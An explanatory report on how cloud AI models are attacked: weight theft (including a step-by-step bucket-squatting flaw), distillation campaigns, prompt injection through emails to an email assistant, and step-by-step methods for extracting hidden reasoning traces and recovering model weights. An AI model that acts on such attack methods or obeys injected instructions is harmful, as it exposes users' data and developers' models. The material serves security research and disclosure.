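# Weight Extraction and Prompt Injection in Cloud AI Services, and the Bug Bounties That Cover Them

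## Cloud model services and bug bounties

A model service is an AI model that runs on a provider's computers and that customers use over the internet. Customers pay for the model's answers but never receive the model itself. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their models this way, and cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft also host other firms' models. Weight extraction is an attack that recovers some or all of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it answers, by querying the model and analysing its replies. Prompt injection is an attack that places instructions in a model's input text to make it depart from what its operator or user intended.

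Several of these companies run bug bounties, which are standing offers to pay outsiders who report qualifying flaws under published rules. For AI models, the companies must decide questions such as whether a model that obeys an instruction in a stranger's email has a flaw, and if so, who is responsible for it. The answers depend a good deal on how a request travels through a model service and who controls each part of the service.

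### The path of a request

For example, a firm might build an email assistant for its employees on a proprietary model, meaning one whose developer keeps the weights secret. A cloud host runs the model. The assistant can read an employee's mailbox and send mail in her name. She might ask it to summarise the messages from suppliers and answer anything urgent.

The employee's words go first to the firm's application, which wraps them in a longer request. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of the company's interfaces, describes what this request contains. It is mainly a list of messages, each with a role. A "developer" message (a "system" message on older models) contains the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, which the model should follow "regardless of messages sent by the user". For the email assistant, these might include the firm's house style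 and a rule against sending contracts outside the firm. A "user" message contains what the employee typed. It can also hold images, files and extra context, such as documents the application looked up before calling the model. The application also sends a list of tools, each with a name and usually a plain-language description and a specification of the inputs it accepts. The email assistant needs two tools, one to read mail and one to send it.

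The service converts all this text into tokens, the units a language model works with. A token may be a whole word or part of one. In OpenAI's sample exchange, a one-line system prompt and a greeting total 19 tokens, and the model's one-line reply is 10. The model receives the system prompt, the employee's request and any pasted documents as one sequence of tokens, with markers showing where each message starts and its role.

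Then the model computes. Its weights are numbers, typically billions of them, that training has fixed. Layer upon layer of arithmetic with these weights turns the token sequence into one score for every token that could come next. These raw scores are the logits. If token *i* has logit *z*ᵢ, its probability is exp(*z*ᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(*z*ⱼ) over all tokens *j*. The logarithm of that probability is the token's logprob:

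logprobᵢ = *z*ᵢ − log Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

Suppose only three tokens existed, with logits of 2, 1 and 0. Their probabilities would be about 67%, 24% and 9%, and their logprobs about −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. The gaps between the logprobs equal the gaps between the logits, because the formula subtracts the same quantity from every logit. Someone who sees all the logprobs therefore knows the logits except for a constant shared by all of them. The service normally draws the next token at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. A "temperature" setting makes the draw more or less predictable.

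Customers can see and adjust some of these numbers. OpenAI will return the logprobs of up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, and it lets the customer add a bias of between −100 and 100 to the logit of any chosen token before the draw. In the three-token case, a bias of 1 on the last token would raise its chance from 9% to 21%. A bias near −100 should in effect ban a token, and one near 100 should in effect force it. Not every model supports every option, and OpenAI warns that newer reasoning models in particular may differ. The options have ordinary uses, such as keeping an unwanted word out of a reply, but they also give an outsider trying to extract the weights more information than finished text would.

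The model may answer with text for the employee or with a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and the inputs for it. The firm's application, not the model, then reads or sends the email. OpenAI cautions that the model may produce malformed inputs or invent parameters that the developer never defined, and tells developers to validate the inputs in code before running anything. Once the application has fetched the suppliers' emails, it adds their text to the list as a "tool" message and sends the whole list back to the model, which may then generate a call to the sending tool. A model that can use tools in this way to act for a user is an agent. When tools are present, the model chooses by default whether to call one, but the application can forbid or require a call.

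By the end of the loop, text from several different people has passed through the same weights.

| Part of the email assistant | Where it lies or enters | Who determines its content |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The host's servers | The model developer, through training |
| System prompt and tool descriptions | The firm's application | The firm |
| Request | A user message | The employee |
| Retrieved documents | A user message | Whoever wrote the documents, inside the firm or outside it |
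| Emails and attachments | A tool message, after the reading tool has run | Anyone who can send mail to the address |

The route in the last row is open to the most people. A supplier, or someone posing as one, can get a paragraph into the model's input with just an email address and no account with the firm, the host or the developer. The weights are much harder to reach. The firm has no copy of them, so an attacker has to break into a system that stores them or infer them from the model's answers.

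### Who is involved, and what each wants protected

The model developer wants the weights kept secret, since anyone who held them could run the model without paying for it. A developer that does not run the service itself has to entrust the model to the cloud host. *Data protection*, published by Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes this arrangement for Bedrock, the AWS model service. In each region where Bedrock operates, AWS keeps one "Model Deployment Account" per developer. After the developer delivers its model, AWS copies the software for running and training it into that account. The weights are presumably stored there too, since the model cannot answer without them. AWS staff own and operate these accounts, and the developer has no access to them.

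Because developers cannot enter the accounts, they cannot see Bedrock's logs or customers' prompts and outputs. It would therefore fall mainly to AWS, as the host, to notice a customer whose queries look like an attempt to extract a model's weights. AWS has made an exception for two recent models from Anthropic. According to AWS's *Data retention*, customers who want Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 must agree to share their prompts and outputs with Anthropic, which can keep them for up to 30 days for trust and safety purposes. For Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier model, any data that AWS retains stays with AWS.

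The host wants to protect its infrastructure and its reputation for keeping customers' data separate. Under what AWS calls shared responsibility, AWS protects the infrastructure that runs its cloud, while the customer is responsible for its own content and for the security settings of the services it uses. AWS also advises customers to give each user only the permissions that the user's job requires. The firm therefore seems to be responsible for deciding whether the email assistant can write to any address or only to colleagues, and for the consequences of that decision.

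The firm is the business customer. It wants to protect its documents, its account credentials and perhaps its system prompt, and to stop others from running up its bill. The employee is the end user. She does not want strangers to read her mail, or the assistant to send messages she never intended. She has probably never dealt with the host or the developer, and may not know which model the assistant uses.

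Outside attackers have different levels of access. One may be a paying customer of the model service, who can send as many queries as their budget and the provider's limits allow. This is the natural position for trying to extract weights. Another may only be able to send an employee an email. A third may watch encrypted network traffic and try to infer information from its pattern. To defend against some of these traffic attacks, OpenAI by default pads streamed replies with random characters to even out their size.

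Security specialists sort what these parties want into confidentiality, integrity and availability. *CIA Triad*, a glossary entry from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), defines the three terms with wording from a US government publication. Confidentiality means that only those with permission can see information, whether private (the employee's mail) or proprietary (the developer's weights). Integrity means that nobody improperly changes or destroys information and that its origin is genuine, so a forged reply in the employee's name would breach it. Availability means that people can reach and use information reliably when they need it.

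### Vulnerabilities, and paying for reports of them

Vulnerability has no single agreed definition. The *vulnerability* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists more than a dozen. Most describe a weakness in a system, its procedures or its controls that someone could exploit. One covers any bug, flaw, weakness or exposure that could lead to a failure of confidentiality, integrity or availability.

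The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a long-established clearing house for vulnerability reports, may have the most useful definition of a vulnerability for AI models. Its *Vulnerability* page covers any conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate a security policy, even an unwritten one. The causes can include design decisions and unexpected interactions between systems, as well as software defects. The definition would therefore cover a case where a supplier's email can make an assistant forward an employee's contracts, even if the reading tool, the sending tool and the model each worked as designed and the firm had never written down that strangers must not give its assistant orders.

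That breadth is a problem for a company that has promised to pay for vulnerabilities. Andrew Paverd, a research manager at Microsoft, said on The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *Hunting for AI Bug Bounty* (2024) that any bounty first needs a clear definition of what counts as a bug. Microsoft uses its "bug bar", a published table that assigns severity levels to types of vulnerability. It had to extend the table to cover AI systems before it could offer rewards for flaws in them.

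A vulnerability disclosure policy tells outsiders how to report a flaw and what testing the organisation permits. A bug bounty usually builds on such a policy by adding payment for valid and impactful findings of certain types. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) distinguished the two in *Binding Operational Directive 20-01* (2020), which required federal civilian agencies to publish disclosure policies but did not require them to offer bounties. CISA noted that payment may attract people who would not otherwise look for flaws, but may also bring in more low-quality reports. An organisation can open its bounty to everyone or restrict it to researchers it selects, and many hire outside platforms to sort the reports.

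A system is "in scope" if the rules permit outsiders to test it, and a type of flaw is in scope if the organisation will consider paying for it. An accurate report can still fail on either count. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, as revised on April 7, 2026, covers the Copilot assistant in web browsers and mobile apps, among other places, but sends researchers who find vulnerabilities in OpenAI's model to OpenAI. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) urges suppliers to set the widest scope they can for testing, because arbitrary boundaries do not hold back real attackers. The guide, dated July 15 and written with the US National Security Agency and agencies in Japan, the Netherlands and the UK, also says researchers should exploit a flaw only as far as needed to confirm that it exists. For the email assistant, that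 would mean testing with a dummy mailbox and a harmless message, without copying any real employee's mail.

The size of a bounty depends largely on severity, a rating of how much harm a flaw could do. Microsoft uses four severity levels. For a high-quality report of a code-injection flaw in Copilot, it pays $30,000 if the flaw is critical, $20,000 if it is important and $5,000 if it is moderate. It pays nothing for a low-severity flaw, regardless of the report's quality.

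Microsoft, rather than the researcher, makes the final judgement on severity. As Paverd described the process in 2024, Microsoft's security staff first reproduce the reported problem, asking the researcher for more information if they need it. They then assess its severity with the engineers, who start work on a fix at the same time. If the report qualifies, Microsoft pays a bounty. Researchers often wait to publish until the company has a mitigation in place, a practice known as coordinated disclosure, and Paverd gave this as one reason why Microsoft works to deadlines. CISA and its partner agencies suggest that a supplier respond to a new report within a set period, such as two to three business days.

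The remaining term, "safe harbour", is an organisation's promise to treat research that follows its policy as authorised and not to take legal action over it. Researchers need this promise because probing someone else's computers can breach anti-hacking laws even when the motive is good. The five agencies offer sample wording that also commits the supplier to make its authorisation known if a third party brings a case, which gives the researcher some help but does not stop the case. The US Justice Department tells federal prosecutors to decline cases where the evidence shows good-faith security research, but TechInformed's *Cyber agencies push disclosure beyond the reporting inbox* points out that this is internal guidance and gives researchers no enforceable right. These limits matter more than usual for a product like the email assistant, because a single test may touch systems that belong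 to the firm, the host and the developer, and a promise from one does not bind the other two.

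## Stolen files, recovered weights and copied behaviour

Bounty rules and news reports use "model theft" for three different attacks. In weight theft, someone gets into a system that stores a model's weights and copies the files. In weight extraction, the attacker works out weights from the model's answers, without access to the files. In distillation, the attacker trains another model on those answers so that it behaves similarly. Lawfare treats "model extraction attacks" as another name for distillation attacks, although distillation doesn't extract any weights.

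| | What the attacker needs | What the attacker ends up holding | What could give the attack away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight theft | A way into a system that stores the files, or help from someone with access | The complete model | A strange login or a very large outgoing transfer |
| Weight extraction | Permission to query the model, numerical output such as logprobs, and a method for working back from it | Some of the weights or, in principle, an equivalent network | Many queries that make odd use of logprobs and logit bias |
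| Distillation | Many answers, a second model to train and the computers to train it on | A different model with some of the same abilities | Masses of similar prompts, often spread over many accounts |

Someone with the stolen files can run the model on their own machines, where the developer cannot log its use, withdraw access or enforce any safeguards. A distiller has the same freedom with the model they train on the original's answers, but must pay for the training and collect more answers whenever the original improves. Weight extraction may recover only one layer of the network, which would not run on its own but would still be something the developer meant to keep secret.

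### How close a copy can be

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Matthew Jagielski and colleagues, 2020) grades a copy, *g*, by how closely it matches the original model, *f*.

An exact copy has the same architecture and weights as the original model *f*. A functionally equivalent copy *g* may have different weights, but *g*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) for every possible input *x*. A high-fidelity copy agrees with the original on most inputs of a chosen kind, so the attacker tries to maximise the probability that *g*(*x*) matches *f*(*x*) for those inputs. The lowest grade is equal task accuracy, where the copy gets as many right answers as the original. The attacker compares *g*(*x*) with the correct answer *y*, and does not care whether the two models agree.

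Stealing the weight files gives an attacker an exact copy, but querying the model generally does not, because different weights can produce identical behaviour. For example, a tiny network might multiply its input by 2, replace any negative result with zero and then multiply by 3. A second network that uses the weights 1 and 6 instead gives the same output for every input. No number of queries could reveal which pair the developer uses, so an attacker who relies on queries can at best establish functional equivalence.

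A high-fidelity copy should repeat the original's errors, while an accurate copy can correct them. According to Jagielski and colleagues, someone who wants a competing product mainly needs accuracy, while someone who plans to attack the original may want fidelity so they can test attacks on the copy without the provider seeing the failed attempts.

### Taking the files

A model's weights take up far more space than documents do, but they can still fit on a single consumer drive. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in two bytes, as is common, takes up two terabytes. Transferring it over a connection of one gigabit per second would take about four and a half hours.

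That size helps the defender somewhat. A reply of 1,000 tokens is about four kilobytes of text, so a machine that answers customers' questions has little need to send terabytes to one destination. A host can cap outgoing traffic or raise an alarm when it jumps. A patient thief could still send the files slowly or in pieces, and someone inside the building could carry out a drive.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the US research organisation RAND, lists 38 attack routes in nine categories. Some are common in other computer break-ins, such as running malicious code on a machine that can read the weights, or using a stolen password. Others involve the developer's suppliers, physical access to the hardware, or employees whom the attacker bribes, threatens or plants. The report also defines five levels of security, the highest of which is meant to withstand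 most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

Weights have also leaked through people who were allowed to have them. Meta gave its first Llama model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week someone had posted the files on a public forum. In January 2024 Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, said that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of its older models. Both leaks came to light because the files appeared in public, which would not happen if a thief kept the weights for private use.

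A flaw in Google's cloud shows how someone could steal weights without breaking into the developer's own network. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* list it as CVE-2026-2473, published on February 20, 2026 and rated high in severity. It affected Vertex AI Experiments, a tool for tracking training runs, from version 1.21.0 until version 1.133.0 fixed it. According to Google, the attacker creates storage "buckets" with predictable names before the victim does, a method known as bucket squatting.

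1. A customer's software needs somewhere to save its files. Google's Cloud Storage keeps files in buckets, and no two customers can have buckets with the same name.
2. The software builds the bucket's name from a fixed pattern, for example by combining the customer's project name with a region. An outsider who knows the pattern and can guess the details can therefore predict the name.
3. The outsider creates a bucket with that name in their own account and sets its permissions so that others can write to it.
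4. The customer's software looks for its bucket and finds that one already exists. If it does not check who owns the bucket, it saves the model there.
5. The outsider, as the bucket's owner, copies the model.

The attacker can also put an altered model in the bucket for the customer to load. Some model file formats can carry executable code, so loading the file may run the attacker's code on the customer's machine. This fits the consequences Google listed: model theft, poisoning and "cross-tenant remote code execution", meaning one customer could run code in another's part of the service. The attacker needed no credentials for the victim's systems.

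The models at risk were presumably those that customers had trained or stored, rather than Google's own. Theft by this route would be hard to spot from traffic alone, because the victim's own software uploads the model and the transfer looks like an ordinary save. Checking who owns the bucket would reveal far more. Google told customers they did not need to do anything, and its bulletin mentions no case of anyone using the flaw.

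### Learning from the answers

Distillation needs no flaw of this kind. It is a standard method of training one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) notes that developers routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models.

A useful training set can be small. Mediafax's *China își antrenează modelele AI cu răspunsurile ChatGPT*, a summary of a Reuters investigation, describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in 2024 selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and used a second OpenAI model to help translate and process them. They then trained Qwen2.5-72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on the resulting 10,750 examples. The training adjusted Qwen's existing weights, and OpenAI's weights never left OpenAI's servers.

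Mediafax points out that distillation is not illegal in itself. The dispute is about companies that systematically collect a commercial model's answers to build a rival, which OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict. Anthropic also does not sell access to its Claude models in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere.

In February 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each complained of such campaigns. Google cited an attack of 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare. In a memo to a US House committee, OpenAI accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American work, as TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reported. Anthropic gave the most detail, counting more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot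 AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

The White House took up the accusation in an April memo quoted by Lawfare. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI set out a more detailed case in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which named these three companies along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said the six had taken billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly reached the models directly, through cloud hosts, through resellers and through "transfer stations", a grey market of intermediaries that hide where a request comes from. According to the agencies, MiniMax also used prompt injection to try to convince Anthropic's coding tool that it was a MiniMax product.

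Anthropic published larger figures the same month. Its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covered misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reported that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba more than 151 million exchanges from over 3,500 accounts between May and July. If replies averaged 1,000 tokens, their text would total about 600 gigabytes. That is the same order of magnitude as the weight files of a very large model, but the text contains no weights, and it left in small pieces that looked like normal service.

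The Hong Kong technology site unwire.hk listed Anthropic's other cases in *Anthropic 揭 7 大 Claude 濫用類別 由網絡攻擊到導彈研發* (2026). DeepSeek accounted for over 12.1 million exchanges in 14 days of July, and Z.AI for over 3.4 million in 17 days. SenseTime, another Chinese company, allegedly bought records of Claude conversations from data suppliers, so it would not have needed to query Claude itself. Moonshot allegedly passed its own customers' questions to Claude, presented the replies as its Kimi model's and kept them for training. This practice also harmed others besides Anthropic, because some of the forwarded requests contained sensitive material, including working login details for an organisation connected with Russia's defence ministry.

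#### What the figures can support

The counts come from the companies making the accusations, and outsiders cannot check them against the query logs. Anthropic also has a policy interest, since it argues in the same post that distillation strengthens the case for limiting chip exports to China. But it based its attributions on more than query volume. Anthropic said it had matched account data to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and compared MiniMax's activity with that company's product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during the MiniMax campaign, nearly half of the traffic moved to it within 24 hours.

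The agencies' claim that distillation is the "core" of these companies' strategy is harder to establish. NSA, CISA and FBI infer it from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but a count of queries doesn't measure how much the companies benefited. The agencies also list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, although they date R1 to early 2025 and OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August of that year. DeepSeek might have used GPT-5's answers for later versions, but not for the original R1. Chinese industry sources cited by Mediafax attribute part of DeepSeek's progress to better algorithms and model designs.

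The Chinese side has mostly replied in general terms. Mao Ning, a spokeswoman for China's foreign ministry, called the US charges groundless and accused Washington of smears, according to unwire.hk. Chinese officials who met US counterparts in July described distillation as a common technique and said they were willing to act on proven theft. Moonshot was more specific, denying in July that it had created its Kimi K3 model by distillation. In October, The Information reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train newer models. Neither company immediately answered Reuters' request for comment, according to The Indian Express' *DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train latest models*.

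Distillation also has defenders in the US. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called it an important principle of the open-source ecosystem and warned that restricting it would put the US at a disadvantage.

#### How a provider might notice

One prompt from a distiller can look innocent. In Anthropic's example, the distiller asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its insights with complete reasoning, which a real analyst might well request. The pattern becomes clear only when variations of the same prompt arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

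Providers can learn much more from a single account's activity in some campaigns than in others. On the busiest day of the campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba, some 3,500 accounts produced nearly three million exchanges. That is about 850 per account, or one every 100 seconds around the clock, which no human user would produce. Moonshot's relay of customer questions sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts in ten days, or fewer than six per account per day. A usage limit on each account would have slowed the Alibaba campaign but would not have caught Moonshot's relay.

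Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists the warning signs that the agencies recommend watching for, including use with no idle periods, new subscriptions that immediately reach their limits, and groups of accounts that behave alike. The agencies also want model developers, cloud hosts and resellers to share information, because a campaign that spreads its traffic among them may look small to each one. A developer that sells through Bedrock, for instance, normally cannot see the prompts that customers send there.

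A provider that suspects distillation can make its answers less useful as training data by varying the style, shortening the reasoning or quietly passing the requests to a weaker model. If the suspicion is wrong, an honest customer receives worse answers without knowing why. Anthropic said in October that new measures had cut the data harvested in distillation attacks by about 90% to 99%. Even if that is right, distillers may turn to another provider.

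### Getting at the hidden reasoning

Many recent models generate a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Providers usually hide these reasoning traces from customers and show a summary instead, partly to hinder distillation.

The traces give a student much more to learn from. If a teacher solves a mathematics problem and replies with a single number, the student learns the answer but must work out for itself how to reach it, perhaps through trial and error that takes a lot of computing. A trace of 2,000 tokens would give it 2,000 tokens to practise predicting, including those that record the approaches the teacher abandoned and the errors it corrected. A distiller should therefore need fewer problems and less computing to reach the same standard.

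OpenAI tested part of this idea in a study described in *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026). It trained two copies of one student model on a teacher model's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One copy saw the teacher's exact reasoning, while the other saw only the final answers, reasoning summaries and tool use that a customer would see. After the first round of training, the copy trained on the exact traces generally did better on cybersecurity tests. After further training by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, that advantage remained only at the largest computing budget tested. With less computing, the other copy did better, as OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reported. The study supports the view that exact traces speed up early training, but it offers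 weaker evidence that hiding them keeps a determined competitor behind for long.

Distillers have tried several ways around the concealment. DeepSeek prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. In the campaign that Anthropic linked to Alibaba, every request included a fixed instruction to make Claude write its reasoning into the reply. The more technical attacks exploit how providers store the traces.

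A provider may encrypt a model's reasoning trace and hand it to the customer's software, which sends it back with the next request. The provider then does not have to store the trace, and the customer cannot read it. But the provider's system decrypts the trace before passing it to a model, so the model can read it. In August 2026, researchers from the University of Tübingen, the Max Planck Institute, MATS Research and the security company Snyk showed how to exploit this. The Indian Express' *Can an AI model's 'reasoning' be extracted?* describes how they gave a strong model's encrypted reasoning to a weaker model from the same company, which was more likely to write it out in plain text. The attack worked against OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all of which then changed their systems. It also threatened users' privacy, because the traces could contain their passwords and access keys.

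Xint, a company that uses AI to find vulnerabilities, discovered a way around OpenAI's repair. When a conversation grows too long, OpenAI's "compaction" feature has a model compress it into a shorter, encrypted item that later requests can carry instead of the full history. OpenAI had stopped customers from replaying one model's reasoning to another. Compaction escaped that check because it ran on the model that had produced the reasoning. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers* sets out what Xint did:

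1. It had GPT-5.6 Sol, a recent model, work on a task and generate hidden reasoning.
2. It asked for a compaction of the conversation, so that the reasoning went into the encrypted item.
3. It sent this item to GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, two older models, and asked them to repeat their input word for word.
4. The older models returned the reasoning as readable text.

Xint said this worked at every level of reasoning effort it tried. It had found the flaw in August. OpenAI fixed it on October 23 and paid a $6,000 bounty, and Xint published its account three days later. The method did not require breaking the encryption or accessing the weights. Xint argued that it made large-scale distillation possible, but did not report training a student model on the recovered traces, so how much they would help can only be inferred.

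By then OpenAI had seen outsiders attempt something similar. On July 24 and 25 it logged 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users that tried to extract hidden reasoning. Users averaged about four requests each, so few of these accounts would have stood out by volume. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* adds that OpenAI traced related activity to over 15,000 users and stopped it by July 28. OpenAI attributed a core group to people associated with Moonshot, but said it could not tell whether everyone involved was working together. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* quotes OpenAI as saying the attempts were "not necessarily successful".

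OpenAI has since reported much stronger defences. In its own automated tests, attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning from the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*. Xint got past an earlier repair, which is a reason to want outside tests as well.

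### A student that agrees 95% of the time

Suppose a new model shares no weights with an older one but gives the same answers on 95% of a set of multiple-choice questions. The new model is a high-fidelity copy, but only for questions like those in the set. It is not an exact copy, because its weights are different, and it is not functionally equivalent, because it answers 5% of the questions differently. If the older model gets 90% of the questions right, the new one could score anything from 85% to 95%, depending on which answers differ.

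None of this shows that the new model learned from the old one. Two developers working independently could each build a model that gets 97.5% of the questions right, and those models would have to agree on at least 95% of them. Shared mistakes, particularly odd ones, would be better evidence, though models can also learn the same mistake from the same public web page.

The Tübingen group faced this problem when it looked for traces of distillation in openly available models. It gave each model 90 questions, along with the first few words of reasoning it had captured from a proprietary model. On some prompts, Kimi K3's continuations were strikingly similar to those of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, while a DeepSeek model and one from the US company Thinking Machines did not resemble the Claude model in this way. The researchers wrote that their work "cannot causally establish distillation".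 Establishing it would also require evidence of how the student's developer got its training data, such as the teacher's query logs.

If logs did show that the developer had trained its model on the older model's answers, the case would be distillation rather than weight theft or weight extraction, because the older model's weights would still be secret. The older model's owner would have lost some of its commercial advantage and would perhaps have a claim for breach of its terms. Changing passwords or repairing a storage system would not prevent a repeat.

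The remaining 5% could matter a good deal. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, warned in April that distillation lets foreign companies release models that "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A student may match its teacher on ordinary questions and still fail on harder ones the test left out. It may also answer requests the teacher would refuse. OpenAI and Anthropic both worry about this, because a student can learn a skill such as finding software flaws from harmless examples without learning when to withhold it.

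## How weights are recovered through a public interface

An attacker can treat each answer from a model service as an equation in which the input and output are known and the weights are unknown. For some simple models, a few answers are enough to solve for all the weights. No published attack appears to recover more than the last layer of a large language model, and the 2024 attacks that recovered that layer relied on interface options that providers have since restricted.

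### Solving for every weight of a simple model

Logistic regression is one of the simplest kinds of model in commercial use. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability. A lender might use it to estimate the chance that an applicant will repay. If *w*·*x* stands for the sum of each input times its weight, and *β* for the constant, the probability is

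*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w*·*x* + *β*)))

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, pointed out how little protection this formula gives. Anyone who sees *p* can undo the conversion:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *w*·*x* + *β*

A model with *d* inputs has *d* weights and one constant, so there are *d* + 1 unknowns. Each confidence score gives one linear equation in those unknowns, and *d* + 1 suitable queries give enough equations to solve for them all.

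Suppose the lender's model has two inputs and the attacker can set them to any value. Three queries will do:

| Inputs sent | Confidence returned | log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 26.9% | −1 | *β* = −1 |
| (1, 0) | 73.1% | 1 | *w*₁ = 2 |
| (0, 1) | 18.2% | −1.5 | *w*₂ = −0.5 |

The attacker can now work out, without querying the model, that it gives 62.2% for the inputs (1, 1). The queries have to be "suitable", meaning that no equation follows from the others. The inputs (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2) lie on one line, so they would reveal only *β* and the sum of the two weights.

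Tramèr and colleagues tried this on Amazon's machine-learning service, using models they had trained in their own accounts as stand-ins for a victim's. Copying one model took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and copying another took 1,485 queries and 149 seconds. At Google's minimum price for such queries at the time, $0.50 per 1,000, either attack would have cost less than a dollar. The copies agreed with the originals on every input the researchers tested. Equation solving does not work on decision trees, which sort an input through a series of questions, so the researchers used the confidence score to identify each input's route through the tree and mapped the routes one at a time.

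Returning only the model's decision and hiding the confidence score is a partial defence. The researchers needed up to 100 times as many queries when they used decisions alone, but they could still build copies of several kinds of model that matched the originals on more than 99% of possible inputs.

### Finding the kinks in a small neural network

A neural network has too many interacting weights to recover in a single round of solving equations. It consists of layers of neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and passes the result through a simple function. A common choice is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) showed that an attacker can exploit the ReLU to recover the weights.

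A ReLU network's output changes in straight lines as its input changes, except at the points where some neuron's weighted sum passes through zero. There the neuron switches on or off and the slope changes abruptly. Take a network with a single neuron:

*f*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = 3 × max(0, 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ − 1)

The attacker, who can see only the output, might proceed like this:

1. Hold *x*₂ at 0 and raise *x*₁. The output stays at 0 until *x*₁ reaches 0.5 and then climbs with a slope of 6. The neuron's weighted sum must therefore be zero at (0.5, 0).
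2. Measure the change in slope at that point in each direction. It is 6 along *x*₁ and 3 along *x*₂, so the first weight is twice the size of the second.
3. Raise both inputs together. The slope changes by 3. Weights of the same sign would have given 9, so the signs differ and the weights are in the ratio 2 to −1.
4. Use the location of the kink to find the constant. If the weights are 2 and −1, the sum is zero at (0.5, 0) only if the constant is −1.

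The attacker cannot tell whether the weights are 2 and −1 or, for example, 4 and −2, but either pair gives a functionally equivalent copy with the right multiplier. The attacker also needs to know on which side of the kink the neuron is active. Here the output is flat on the inactive side, but in a larger network the slopes from other neurons make that side hard to identify. A layer with *n* neurons has 2ⁿ combinations of active sides to try.

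After recovering the first layer, the attacker can calculate its output for any input and repeat the procedure on the second. Deeper layers take more work because, at any one kink, some neurons in the previous layer are switched off, and the weights attached to them can't be recovered from that kink. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) explains that the attacker has to collect several kinks that belong to the same neuron and piece its weights together from them.

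Carlini and colleagues recovered a digit-recognition network with about 100,000 weights in under an hour, using about three million queries. The copy's output never differed from the original's by more than 2⁻²⁵, or about 0.00000003. The researchers compared the task to breaking a cipher, where an analyst chooses messages, studies their encrypted forms and infers the secret key. Unlike ciphers, which are carefully designed to resist such attacks, neural networks are designed mainly to give accurate answers.

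However, the attacker had to know the network's architecture, be able to send any numbers as inputs, and see complete outputs computed in 64-bit arithmetic. The precision matters because the attacker measures slopes by making tiny changes to the input, and rounding errors can be larger than the resulting change in output.

#### When the model returns only a label

Many image classifiers return a word such as "dog" or "car" and no numbers, so an attacker cannot measure slopes. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) presented the first method for making a functionally equivalent copy in this setting. According to *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024), the method's running time grew so quickly that it worked only on networks with up to four hidden neurons.

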